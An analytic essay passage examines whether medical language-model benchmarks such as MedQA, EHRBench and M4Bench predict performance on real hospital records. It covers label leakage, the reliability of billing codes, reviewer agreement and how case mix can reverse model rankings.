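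Alaa and colleagues don't discuss one pattern in the table. Four of the five leaderboard models beat Llama 3 on MedQA, but all five did worse than Llama 3 on the notes. PMY MedLlama, for example, was 21 points ahead on the exam and 12 points behind on the notes. If most of these models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, as several of the names suggest, their developers may have improved their exam scores while making them worse at reading messy notes. Those changes would still move a model up a leaderboard. However, the paper doesn't say which size of Llama 3 it tested, and a larger Llama 3 might do better on notes because of its size alone.

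### Item by item

The paper understates how well individual questions predict accuracy on notes, because it compares α with overall accuracy, which hides most of the difference between α and β. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of notes when it had answered the matching question correctly (α), only 9 points above its overall accuracy. But it was right on about 9% of notes when it had not (β).

α and β also differ widely for Biomerge, Orpomed and JSL MedLlama, by 27 to 31 points. The difference is 17 points for Llama 3 and small for Chimera Llama and GPT-4. So for more than half of the models, a wrong answer on the exam was a fairly strong sign that the model would also be wrong about the matching patients.

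The recalculation assumes that a model's MedQA accuracy in the table covers the same questions as its notes, and that each question has the same number of notes. The paper doesn't confirm the first assumption. If PMY MedLlama had got only 50% of the matched questions right, instead of 75%, its β would be 0.27, still well below its α of 0.45. Whenever α is above a model's overall accuracy on the notes, β has to be below it, so α would still be higher than β if the assumptions were wrong, though the size of the gap could change. Rounding matters less, and could put PMY MedLlama's β anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.13.

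Sampling error is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report confidence intervals or how many questions it matched. Suppose there were 400. PMY MedLlama would have got 100 wrong. Even if all ten notes for a question provided no more information than one, the 36-point difference between its α and β would have a margin of error of about 8 points. GPT-4's 3-point difference would have a margin of about 10, so the true difference could easily be zero.

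GPT-4's missing answers can't easily explain why the difference between its α and β is so small. If it skipped notes at random, α and β would shrink by the same proportion and their ratio would stay the same. But GPT-4's α is only about 1.1 times its β, compared with 5 times for PMY MedLlama. For missing answers to explain that low ratio, they would have to be concentrated on notes whose exam questions GPT-4 had answered correctly.

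### What did the models see?

The paper describes the task in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, Alaa and colleagues say a likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that MedQA provides answer choices, which real clinical reasoning lacks. In the appendix, they say they gave the models each note with the question and its answer choices. If the appendix is right, missing choices can't explain the drop.

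The appendix also changes what the scores mean. Picking one of four options at random gives the right answer 25% of the time, so Orpomed's 24% and GPT-4's 28% on the notes would be about as good as guessing, and PMY MedLlama's β of 0.09 would be much worse.

A model can do worse than guessing if it keeps choosing the same wrong option. For example, a model that ignores the text and always picks the option that looks most like an exam answer will give the same answer to the exam question, for Mrs Novak and for the nine other patients. It will be right every time if that answer is the heart attack and wrong every time if it is reflux. This model has an α of 1 and a β of 0, even though its answers don't depend on the notes.

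An α of 1 was supposed to indicate perfect criterion validity. But because both tests used the same answer options, it could just as well mean that a model had memorised the answers to MedQA or strongly preferred some options. This is the problem with shared methods that Campbell and Fiske warned about. Some of the large differences between α and β may come from the options and not from medical knowledge. The researchers could have checked this by showing the models the options without any note, or by swapping in new wrong options.

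If the models had to answer in their own words, as the main text says, a β of 0.09 is unremarkable, and the differences between α and β are better evidence that exam answers carry over to patients. But then part of the drop in accuracy comes from the change of format. On the simple assumption that the models could answer some questions without seeing the options and picked at random among four options for the rest, an average MedQA accuracy of 61% means that they could answer 48% without the options. Removing the options would therefore account for 13 of the 25 points that the models lost.

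Alaa and colleagues separately tested how the number of answer options affects accuracy, using GPT-3.5, three versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on MedQA and two other sets of medical questions. Every model's accuracy fell as the number of options rose from two to seven. Some of this drop is inevitable, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and a seventh of the time with seven. The result confirms that a multiple-choice score depends on the format as well as on a model's medical knowledge. It gives little evidence about performance on hospital notes, because all the questions came from exams.

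Label leakage, where the text given to a model contains the answer, is another problem. The researchers removed the Plan "to avoid bias", but they had found the notes by searching for the answer under "Assessment and Plan". In Mrs Novak's note the Assessment names the heart attack, so a model given it would only have to copy the diagnosis. Many doctors write the two parts as one section, and in those notes removing the Plan may have removed the Assessment too. The researchers don't report whether it did. Most notes probably did not contain the answer, since models that could copy it should have been right far more often than 48% of the time.

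If the Assessment was removed, some notes may not have contained enough information to find the answer. Mrs Novak's note would still have her troponin results, but a note from a patient's fifth day on the ward might record only a normal temperature and a good night's sleep. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* lists this as a basic difference between licensing exams and practice. An exam item contains everything needed to answer it, while clinicians have to gather some of the information themselves. GPT-4's missing answers may have been sensible if the note did not support any of the options.

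Alaa and colleagues do not report a comparison with doctors answering the same questions from the same notes, which would have shown how many were answerable. Without it, Llama 3's 48% could be a poor result or close to the best anyone could do.

### Same answer, different patient

The researchers matched questions to patients by the correct answer alone. This lets a computer search thousands of notes, but two patients can share a drug or a diagnosis and have little else in common.

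Suppose Mrs Novak's ward doctor had added "acid reflux, continue omeprazole" to the plan. The search could then retrieve her note for an exam question whose correct answer is reflux. A model that read her troponin results and answered "heart attack" would be right about why she was in hospital but would be marked wrong. The same kind of error could occur if a note said the doctors had ruled out a clot in the lungs and the search didn't recognise the negation.

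The problem may be worse for questions whose answer is a drug. An exam question might describe a man with a dry cough and ask which of his medicines is causing it. The answer is lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that is well known for causing one. But most hospital patients who take lisinopril don't have the cough. The search would find ten patients who take the drug, and for most of them the model would have to say which medicine is causing a cough they don't have.

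The paper also doesn't explain what happened to questions whose answer is something other than a drug or a diagnosis, such as an enzyme or the right thing to say to a grieving relative. If the researchers dropped them, the experiment covers only part of MedQA.

Bad matches could produce both of the paper's negative findings even if MedQA were a good test, because they make the notes look harder than they are and weaken the link between exam answers and patients. But they would affect every model, so they can't easily explain why Llama 3 lost 6 points while PMY MedLlama lost 39. Alaa and colleagues accept that matching on the correct answer might not be the best measure of clinical similarity, and suggest that researchers and clinicians should agree on a standard.

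One way to avoid the problem is to keep the patient and the question the same and change only how much of the record the model is given. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a set of 1,500 questions about obstetric and gynaecological patients, compares models' answers when they are given only the relevant evidence with their answers when they are given fuller records. Three resident doctors checked 100 of the questions, and their combined judgement was that 96 of the reference answers were correct, one was incorrect and three were uncertain. This design can isolate the effect of a long, cluttered record, but it can't test MedQA because nobody has linked ObGynLongBench's questions to exam items.

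### Is MedQA about the right things?

Alaa and colleagues also tested MedQA's content validity by comparing its questions with hospital notes. They had a language model sort 100 progress notes from hospital wards and 100 from outpatient clinics into 15 categories by the main task the doctor was performing. The categories included diagnosis, treatment or management, drug interactions, side effects and medical ethics. They did the same for MedQA questions. MedQA covered a range of the categories, but had too much diagnosis and too little treatment compared with the notes.

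The choice of notes probably exaggerates this difference. Doctors write progress notes about patients already under their care, when they often know the diagnosis and are adjusting the treatment. Notes from an emergency department would contain more diagnosis. Allowing only one category per note also hides overlap, since a typical note for Mrs Novak involves both diagnosis and treatment. But managing known illnesses is a large part of medicine, and an exam made up mostly of diagnosis questions gives little evidence about it.

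For the other comparison, the researchers used cTAKES, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to a shared list of concepts called the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). For example, it should find a symptom, a laboratory test and a drug in "chest pain, troponin raised, given aspirin". They ran it on all 1,273 questions in their MedQA set. The hospital notes contained far more concepts than the exam vignettes.

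The concept counts show that hospital notes are longer and mention more medical concepts than MedQA's vignettes, which few doctors would dispute. They don't show which illnesses, drugs or tests MedQA leaves out. The researchers could have found this out from their data, since cTAKES identifies each concept, but they reported only the counts.

They suggest that the clutter may explain why MedQA predicts performance on the notes so poorly, because irrelevant details distract language models. They could have tested this by checking whether the models did worse on notes with more concepts. Later evidence suggests that newer models, at least, have much more trouble using the relevant facts than finding them. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, ten models working on real-world laboratory scenarios in Chinese scored 0.770 on average for identifying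 the clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations.

### The case for benchmarks

The experiment's weaknesses don't undermine the paper's main argument that people should test benchmarks before relying on them. Alaa and colleagues discuss three objections to that argument, all from people who doubt that benchmarks are worth saving.

Some critics say that medicine changes too quickly for a fixed test, as new drugs arrive and patient populations shift. Others want to measure whether models improve doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues answer that this usually requires building a model into a health system, which most researchers can't do. A third group would replace fixed questions with simulated conversations, but a simulation is also a constructed test, so someone would have to show that it measures the right thing. Alaa and colleagues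 think benchmarks will survive because they are the easiest way to compare new models, and want hospitals to help validate them.

In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, their co-author Deborah Raji suggests building benchmarks by interviewing experts about their actual workflow and collecting the questions people ask a model in pilot use. A benchmark built this way might need less correction later than one that began as an exam, but someone would still have to check whether its scores predicted anything.

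### Newer models

The seven models' scores are out of date, so the 36% average on hospital notes is not a reliable estimate of what current models can do. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has archived its MedQA leaderboard because almost all recent models score so highly. GPT-4o Mini ranks 81st of the 95 models listed, with 72.44%, about what GPT-4 and PMY MedLlama scored in the experiment.

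Scores also depend heavily on the testing procedure. The lowest-scoring model on the list, Command R+, got 2.65%, when random guessing would give about 25%. It almost certainly failed to answer in the expected form. GPT-4's 28% on the notes may have a similar cause.

No one has yet published a repeat of the matching experiment with newer models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions, calls for comparing its model rankings with those from MedQA. Its authors know of no current clinical benchmark that has systematically made such a comparison. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address how their scores relate to clinical performance.

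Alaa has since worked on new benchmarks. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Golchini and colleagues, 2025), a project from Alaa's laboratory, uses tasks built directly from 25,174 de-identified notes on 3,437 patients. The tasks follow an emergency visit from triage to final diagnosis. This avoids matching patients to exam questions, but the results provide no information about individual MedQA items. Alaa also co-authored *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), which tested six leading models against each other in a round-robin on a benchmark that researchers can regenerate. It did not repeat the comparison with hospital notes.

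Much of the material for a better test of rankings already exists. *MedGuideX* (2026), which presents a method for training models on clinical guidelines, measures accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA questions, 1,000 emergency cases from ER-Reason and 1,000 cases from a Boston hospital's records. Running the same three tests on a few dozen unrelated models would give a much more reliable ρ than seven models can. Estimating α or β would also require matching the questions to the cases.

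The closest later experiment, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, matched in the opposite direction, from cases to exam questions. Members of the public asked a language model for help with written scenarios, and doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each one. The researchers used these lists to find 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with the results of the people who had used it.

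GPT-4o scored higher on the exam questions than its users did on the scenarios in all 20 comparisons. Llama 3 did so in 19 and Command R+ in 17. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. That drop is larger than any in the hospital experiment, partly because the users had to describe the problem to the model and then act on its reply.

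## How does a record become a test item, and is its answer right?

Alaa and colleagues kept the exam's questions and replaced the patients. Researchers who build cases directly from records have no exam question to start from, so they have to choose a question, decide how much of the record the model may read, and find an answer to treat as correct (the reference label). A mistake in any of these steps can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

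### From file to question

A good item starts with a decision that somebody faced. At midnight, Mrs Novak's emergency doctor had only the first of her two troponin results, and had to judge what was causing her pain and whether she could go home. A researcher who picks midnight as the decision point gives the model everything the doctor could see by then, and nothing later. The label comes from later evidence, here the second troponin result and the narrowed artery.

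Later evidence can show what the patient had, but not always what the doctor should have done. With a first troponin of 19, the sensible step at midnight is to keep her and repeat the test. That would still have been sensible if the second result had also been 19 and the cause had turned out to be reflux. To label a question about the next step, researchers need people who judge the case without hindsight. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe such a review for patients recovering from pancreatic surgery in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. The reviewers see only what the record contained by 06:00 on the third day and judge whether each patient is recovering as expected, without knowing who later had complications.

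Even the time of an entry can be ambiguous. A nurse may draw blood at 01:10, the laboratory may finish the test at 01:50, and the doctor may open the result at 02:05. If a researcher sets the cutoff at 01:30 and uses the time of the blood draw, the model gets a result that nobody had seen yet. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, recommend using the time when the system stored each entry, fixing the moment of decision in advance, and stating when each kind of data became available.

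The cutoff for including notes has to be the same whatever the answer turns out to be. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether patients will go home the day after spine surgery. For patients who did, the researchers used only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who left on the fifth day after surgery could therefore contribute notes from the second and third days, which reveal that the patient did not go home on the first. Using only notes from the day of surgery for every patient would have avoided this.

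### How the answer leaks in

Mrs Novak's discharge summary gives her diagnosis in its first line, so a researcher who wants to turn the summary into a test item has to remove that line. Other parts of the summary can also reveal the diagnosis. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) removes the discharge diagnosis and the sections around it but keeps the "Brief Hospital Course", which describes the stay. In Mrs Novak's case, that section would mention the stent.

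*Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA* (2025) splits each discharge summary into phases and shows a model only the phases that a clinician would have had at the time. This is a better method, but the summary is still written at the end of the stay. A doctor who knows that the patient had a heart attack may describe the pressure behind her breastbone in detail and leave out the reflux. Notes written during the stay are less prone to this bias.

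An order can reveal the answer without naming it. A model given the order for Mrs Novak's blood thinner or her bed in cardiology can guess the diagnosis without the second troponin result.

The drug list at discharge is just as revealing, since few people without heart disease go home on aspirin, a second anti-clotting drug and a statin. For *Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes* (2025), experts matched prescriptions with the diagnoses that explain them, 240 pairs from 20 notes, to test whether models can infer illnesses that a note doesn't state. If a diagnosis test includes the drug list, a model can use the same link to infer the answer from the treatment.

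Filters based on dates and document types miss some of these clues. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that progress notes often contain planning language well before formal discharge. A note about arranging transport home has a valid date, but it mostly gives the model a decision the team has already made.

Ramadan and colleagues measured how much a leak can inflate a model's accuracy. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston hospital collection, to train three simple statistical models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model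 reached 0.976, higher than published models that also used many other kinds of data.

The codes that contributed most to the predictions included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Coders finalise these codes after discharge, so nobody could have used them for prediction during the stay. One model also relied heavily on a code for a scratched cornea, perhaps because clinicians record such a minor injury only when the patient is otherwise stable.

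The documentation of the MIMIC collections warns against using codes from a stay to predict events within that stay. Even so, Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 well-cited studies that predicted such events had used those codes. Most of these studies used conventional prediction models, but researchers build language model benchmarks from the same collections and can easily make the same mistake.

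### What the doctor already suspected

A record can pass every check for leakage and still contain strong clues to the answer. A model given Mrs Novak's file as it stood at midnight can fairly be shown the orders for an ECG, a troponin test and aspirin, because her doctor had already placed them. But those orders also show that an experienced doctor suspected a heart problem.

If the doctor had thought only of reflux, the record would describe the patient's meals and antacids, and might contain no troponin result. A model tested on that record couldn't ask whether the pain had spread to her arm. So a case built from a record mostly tests whether a model can complete reasoning that a clinician began. Past records are poorly suited to testing whether a model can begin that reasoning itself, which is a large part of diagnosis.

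Yang and colleagues separate this problem from leakage because checking dates doesn't solve it. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models were given only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. The care team's activity is evidently a good guide to how ill they think a patient is.

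They also describe two tests of a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a large maker of EHR software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version of the tool had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A newer version's AUROC barely changed under a similar restriction, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Researchers therefore need to measure how much each model depends on clinicians' suspicions. The drop in AUROC is only a rough measure of this, because moving the cutoff also changes which patients and predictions remain.

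Someone building a benchmark could do the same by setting two cutoffs for each case, one before the first order that reveals a suspicion and one after. Deleting only the orders would leave other signs of the suspicion in the record, because a worried team also takes a patient's blood pressure more often.

### Where the answer comes from

Mrs Novak's file offers several possible labels, and the table shows what each would look like.

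| Source of the label | Mrs Novak's label | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing code | I21.4, entered a week after discharge | The code may reflect a suspicion, a misreading or a billing rule |
| Problem list, the running list of a patient's conditions | Acid reflux, and a heart attack if someone adds it | Old entries stay and new ones are missing |
| Treating doctor's decision | Blood thinner and admission to cardiology | It records what the doctor did, which may not have been best |
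| Rule-based definition | Heart attack, if troponin passes a limit and rises by a set amount | Other illnesses can meet the rule |
| Later outcome | Narrowed artery; return visit after 18 days | Treatment changes it, and another hospital may hold the record |
| Review by several specialists | Heart attack, if they agree | They all read the same incomplete file |

Billing codes are easiest to collect, and researchers have tested them most. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that compared codes with another source, usually the patient's chart. Positive predictive value, the share of patients with a code who have the illness, matters most for a benchmark built from coded patients. It ranged from 59.4 to 91.1% in the middle half of results. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the illness who have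 the code, ranged from 44.0 to 91.4%. A benchmark that takes its answers from codes could easily have one wrong label in ten, and for some illnesses four in ten.

The accuracy of a diagnosis code depends on the illness. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (Kang, Tseng and Wei, 2026) checked codes for 23 chronic conditions at a Los Angeles health system and found an average positive predictive value of 90%. The value was 100% for blood cancers but 75% for osteoporosis and 63% for an overactive thyroid. Epic's software prompts doctors for a diagnosis with every order, so they sometimes enter the illness they are testing for, and the code remains when the test comes back normal. The figures for single conditions are imprecise because each comes from about 20 charts. For osteoporosis, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to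 91%.

Heart attacks can be especially hard to code correctly. *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies* compares discharge codes with reviewers' judgments for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The codes' positive predictive value was 81 to 97% for pneumonia, kidney injury, stroke and blood clots, but only 33% for heart attacks, probably because severe infections can damage heart muscle and raise troponin without a blocked artery. This value may be much higher for patients without COVID-19, but researchers labeling chest-pain cases by code should check a sample first.

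Problem lists with dated entries are better than billing codes for telling what doctors knew at the time. Ramadan and colleagues note that MIMIC doesn't include problem lists. Yang and colleagues warn that clinicians document suspicions unevenly and often late, but Yang and colleagues give no error rate.

Rule-based definitions apply the same criteria to every patient. In *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes*, reviewers counted a patient as diabetic if the chart contained a doctor's diagnosis, a high enough result on a long-term blood sugar test, or an earlier prescription for a diabetes drug. When the researchers counted billing codes in any position, they found 95.9% of these patients and wrongly included 1.2% of the others. They found 80.3% when they counted only the code for the main reason for the stay. Two teams that both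 label diabetes "by code" could therefore disagree about many patients if one counts every code and the other counts only the main one.

An outcome such as death leaves less room for interpretation, but it also depends on the treatment the patient received. Suppose a model is given the record of a patient with an infection and predicts a high risk of death. The doctors give antibiotics early and the patient survives. The prediction then looks wrong, even though the risk may have been high before treatment.

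### How far do reviewers agree?

Researchers often use expert review as the standard for judging everything else. In the study by Kang and colleagues, two trained staff members read the same charts, following a written protocol for each condition. They agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.96 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1). Most of the questions were about whether the chart contained specific evidence, so two reviewers can agree on the answers and both miss an illness that nobody recorded.

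Agreement is lower when the task needs more judgement. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two internal medicine doctors independently judged whether a summary of the hospital stay covered each of 300 sentences from patients' notes. They disagreed on at least 57. On another 58, they agreed with each other but not with the language model GPT-5-mini. A third clinician then agreed with the model on 26 of those.

Here, treating two doctors' agreement as final would have counted the model wrong in 26 cases where a third clinician thought it was right. The researchers think most of these sentences were borderline between two labels. Labelling sentences isn't the same as diagnosing patients, but clinical cases have borderline answers too. For those cases, a benchmark can accept more than one answer or report how many reviewers chose each.

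### Decisions and untested patients

The treating doctor's decision is a convenient label because every file contains one. The label is nearly always right about what the doctor did, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a model made a good choice, which is what most people who read a benchmark score want to know. The doctor may have been tired, the ward may have been full, or the patient may have refused the better treatment. If Mrs Novak's doctor had sent her home after the first troponin test, the label would be "discharge", and a model that recommended a second test would be marked wrong, even though that was the more careful choice.

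Diagnoses have a related problem, known as selective labels. Doctors can only confirm an illness in patients they test, and they choose whom to test. Suppose 100 people with chest pain go home without a second troponin test, and three of them are having a heart attack. Their records list reflux or muscle pain. A model that correctly identifies those three will appear to have raised three false alarms.

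Studies rarely show how many cases ordinary records miss, because that requires testing everyone. *Accuracy of ICD Influenza Discharge Diagnosis Codes in Hospitalized Adults* covers 13,545 patients with flu-like illness in the Valencia region of Spain over six seasons, all of whom had a PCR test. The test found influenza in 2,257 patients, but 1,385 (61%) of these had no influenza code in the discharge letter. If a benchmark had used those letters as its answer key, a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would have been marked wrong on all 1,385. After statistical adjustment, about a quarter of the patients with an influenza code did not have influenza.

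Some codes may be missing for clerical reasons, since a doctor can know that a patient has influenza and write only "pneumonia". The model would lose the same marks whatever the reason for the missing code. The loss should be smaller for illnesses that doctors test for routinely and larger for those they seldom consider.

Rules have the same problem, because a rule can only use tests that somebody ordered. In the Canadian diabetes study, only 12.9% of patients had the long-term blood sugar test during their stay. For most of the others, the label depended on whether a doctor had already diagnosed or treated diabetes.

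Researchers can leave out untested patients, but then the benchmark contains mainly people whom doctors already suspected of having the illness. They can instead count untested patients as healthy, but this penalises a model for catching illnesses that doctors missed. Following patients for some weeks helps with illnesses that soon become obvious, such as heart attacks, provided the patients return to the same hospital. The best solution is to test everyone, but this has to be done while the patients are still at the hospital.

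### When wrong labels change the ranking

Wrong labels can change the ranking of models as well as their scores if they lower some models' scores more than others'. The following example shows how this can happen.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases and the chart's diagnosis is wrong in 10 of them. Model A diagnoses 95 cases correctly, including those 10, but gets no credit for the 10, so it scores 85. Model B diagnoses only 80 cases correctly, and the chart is right in all 80. In the 10 cases where the chart is wrong, Model B gives the same wrong diagnosis and gets credit for it, so it scores 90.

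| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly right, of 100 cases | 95 | 80 |
| Marked right on the 90 correct labels | 85 | 80 |
| Marked right on the 10 wrong labels | 0 | 10 |
| Score | 85 | 90 |

Model A is 15 points better and appears to be 5 points worse. In general,

score = true accuracy − correct answers marked wrong + wrong answers marked right

For Model A this is 95 − 10 + 0 = 85, and for Model B it is 80 − 0 + 10 = 90. Ten wrong labels can lower one model's score by up to 10 points and raise another's by up to 10, so they can hide a true lead of up to 20 points.

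Wrong labels do much less harm if they are unrelated to the models' answers. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, each question has four options, and a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong ones. A model that is truly right 95% of the time then scores about 85.7%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 72.7%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 13, but the better model still scores higher on average.

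Wrong labels are most dangerous when a model repeats the chart's mistakes. That can happen if developers trained it on similar records, or if it has learned to follow hints about what the doctor suspected. If Mrs Novak's doctor had wrongly settled on reflux and filled the note with evidence for it, a model that relied on the note would repeat the error and be marked correct. A model that relied less on it might use the troponin result to reach a different diagnosis and be marked wrong.

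Model A's measured lead would also shrink if Model B's answers to the 10 mislabelled cases were wrong but different from the chart's. Model A would still score 85, and Model B would score 80. This order is correct, but it would reverse if Model A's true accuracy were 88, because it would then score 78. This can happen when the mislabelled cases are also the difficult ones, where the better model has most of its advantage.

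Researchers don't have to review every label to find out. When two models give the same answer to a case, they get the same mark whatever the label is, so only the cases on which they differ can affect which one scores higher. In the example, there are at most 25 such cases. Specialists could review them without knowing which model gave which answer. Reviewing only the cases that Model A was marked wrong on would be unfair, because it would leave Model A's undeserved marks in place.

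### EHRBench and its million questions

Specialist review is slow, so some researchers have tried to produce labels automatically. In *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) made 960,067 questions from three collections of hospital records: two versions of MIMIC and a private collection from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

The test items started from the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions for each hospital stay, taken from billing codes. A medical language model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, picked out pairs that seemed to belong together, such as high blood sugar and insulin. A program then searched SemMedDB, a database of medical relations extracted automatically from research abstracts, and kept a pair only if the database contained support for it and nothing against it. The wrong answer options came from the language model and from other patients' records, and the program removed any that the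 database suggested could also be right.

Of 465,748 candidate relations, 62,786 (13.5%) remained. Each became up to 16 questions through rewording, reordering the answer options and varying the number of options. The benchmark therefore contains far fewer independent facts than its 960,067 questions.

In one of the researchers' examples, the patient has a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe) and high blood sugar, and the question is which treatment the patient probably received. The answer is insulin, and the other options include magnesium sulfate and furosemide. The database check is good at catching relations the language model invented. If the model had paired high blood sugar with an antibiotic, the program would probably have found no support for the pair and discarded it.

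The check tests whether a relation is plausible in general, but a label has to be right for one patient. Because the check uses only the code, it can't show whether the patient had high blood sugar, whether they received insulin for that reason, or whether insulin was the best choice.

The filter may also make the questions more like an exam. It is most likely to keep relations that are common in the literature, so it tends to remove the unusual combinations that make real patients difficult. Xie and colleagues examined 225 of the rejected relations and judged about 24% to be clinically plausible. If that share holds for all the rejected relations, the filter removed roughly 97,000 plausible ones, more than it kept. The quality checks the researchers list for the relations they kept are all automatic, so the share of wrong labels among them is unknown.

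Xie and colleagues group the events in EHRBench by stay, partly because many of the diagnoses are codes that summarise the stay at discharge. The questions therefore don't represent decisions made during a stay. A diagnosis question shows some of a patient's codes and asks for another. For Mrs Novak, it might list diabetes and high blood pressure and ask which further diagnosis is likely. It would not include her ECG or troponin, and the model would not have to make a decision while some results are still missing. Questions about a patient's next stay are better in this respect, because the answer comes later than the information shown.

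Most questions show only three events from the record. When the researchers raised the number of background events from two to six, the larger models' accuracy changed by less than one point. They interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that the rest of the patient's history hardly affects the answer, which would be a weakness in a test of clinical decisions.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether a program could answer by picking the option closest in meaning to the question. With six options, the best version got 36.9% of diagnosis questions right, against 39.6% for the small model Llama 3 8B. On questions about the next stay, it got 35.3% right, against 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.2 scored far higher, with 68.1% and 55.1%, so this kind of matching can't explain the top results, though it could explain a good part of the lowest scores.

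The researchers treat their ranking of 31 models as evidence that the benchmark works, since newer and larger models did best, with GPT-5.2 first at 70.9%. But a test of textbook knowledge would probably produce the same order. Using hospital cases to check an exam's ranking also requires evidence that the labels are right, independent of how the models rank. If researchers accept the cases because they give the expected ranking, agreement with the exam proves very little.

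The results also depended on which language model wrote the questions. Xie and colleagues used two other models to rebuild part of the benchmark from the same 400 patients, then tested six models on each version. The rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but Qwen3 8B came third on the original model's questions and fifth on those from one of the others.

### M4Bench and its published rules

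*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent, a model that can write and run programs, can use a hospital database to work out a value for every patient, such as a severity score or whether the patient has sepsis. The benchmark has 28 such tasks, 26 of them on MIMIC-IV. Its answer key comes from running public code that turns clinical definitions into rules and that researchers already use widely.

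For suspected infection, the code looks for an antibiotic together with a culture, a laboratory test that tries to grow bacteria from a sample. The culture must come within the 72 hours before the antibiotic or the 24 hours after it. This rule gives 949,901 rows of answers, one for each antibiotic order. An advantage over labels of untraceable origin is that anyone with access to the data can rerun the code, see why a row has its label and challenge the rule.

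The rule can still be wrong about patients. Two clinicians reviewed each task, and Ill and colleagues published the main flaws from these reviews. The rule for infection counts too broad a range of cultures, so it labels some patients as infected who probably aren't, and this error carries over to the sepsis labels. The code for SOFA, a score of how badly a patient's organs are failing, gives any organ without data zero points, the score for a normal organ. Another rule leaves out angiotensin II, a drug for dangerously low blood pressure.

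Some labels also use information from after the decision. For example, the estimate of a patient's usual kidney function relies partly on discharge codes. Ill and colleagues therefore describe the tasks as looking back over a completed stay and don't claim to test prediction at the bedside.

The researchers kept the flawed rules because changing them would have meant rerunning the affected tasks. They say that scores measure agreement with the code, not clinical correctness. An agent would lose marks for treating a missing liver test as unknown and gain them for copying the code's shortcut, as Model B gained marks by copying the chart.

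The agents' scores depended heavily on whether they were given the conventions behind the answer key. GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5 matched about 70% of the key's values on average, and about 84% when they had written guidance on how to do each calculation. Even with the guidance, only 25 of 280 attempts passed every check. On ten of the tasks, the researchers also tried giving the agents the text of the reference code. The average match was almost the same as with the guidance, but 49 of 100 attempts passed every check, compared with 7 of 100 with the guidance. An agent can evidently apply a definition fairly well and still fail because it chose a different time window or broke a tie differently.

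The clinicians reviewed the rules, so they could catch a definition that departs from medical practice. Their review was less suited to finding individual patients for whom a reasonable rule gives the wrong answer, because that would require reading charts. All four reviewers were also co-authors, so the review was not independent. Ill and colleagues want future versions to include answers that clinicians have agreed on alongside those from the code, so that researchers can see which the clinicians support when an agent and the code disagree.

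## Whose patients and which cases does the result apply to?

Even when every label is correct, a model's accuracy on hospital records depends on which cases the researchers chose. Case mix is the make-up of a set of cases by disease, severity, setting and type of patient. A different case mix can raise or lower every model's score, and can also change which model ranks first.

### How a ranking reverses

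Suppose Model A diagnoses 90% of simple cases correctly but only 50% of complex ones, while Model B gets 80% and 70%. The table shows how each would do on a benchmark of mostly simple cases and in a referral hospital with mostly complex ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on simple cases | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on complex cases | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Benchmark with 80% simple cases | 0.82 | 0.78 |
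| Hospital with 30% simple cases | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Model A scores 4 points higher than the other model on the benchmark but 11 points lower in the referral hospital. The two models tie when two thirds of the cases are simple, so the benchmark's ranking holds for a clinic where more than two thirds of patients have simple problems, but not for the hospital.

The hospital can work this out without running either model, as long as the benchmark's makers publish accuracy for each group:

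expected accuracy at the hospital = Σ (share of group g at the hospital × accuracy on group g in the benchmark)

Model A's weighted average is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62. If one model does better than another in every group, it also does better overall for any mix of those groups.

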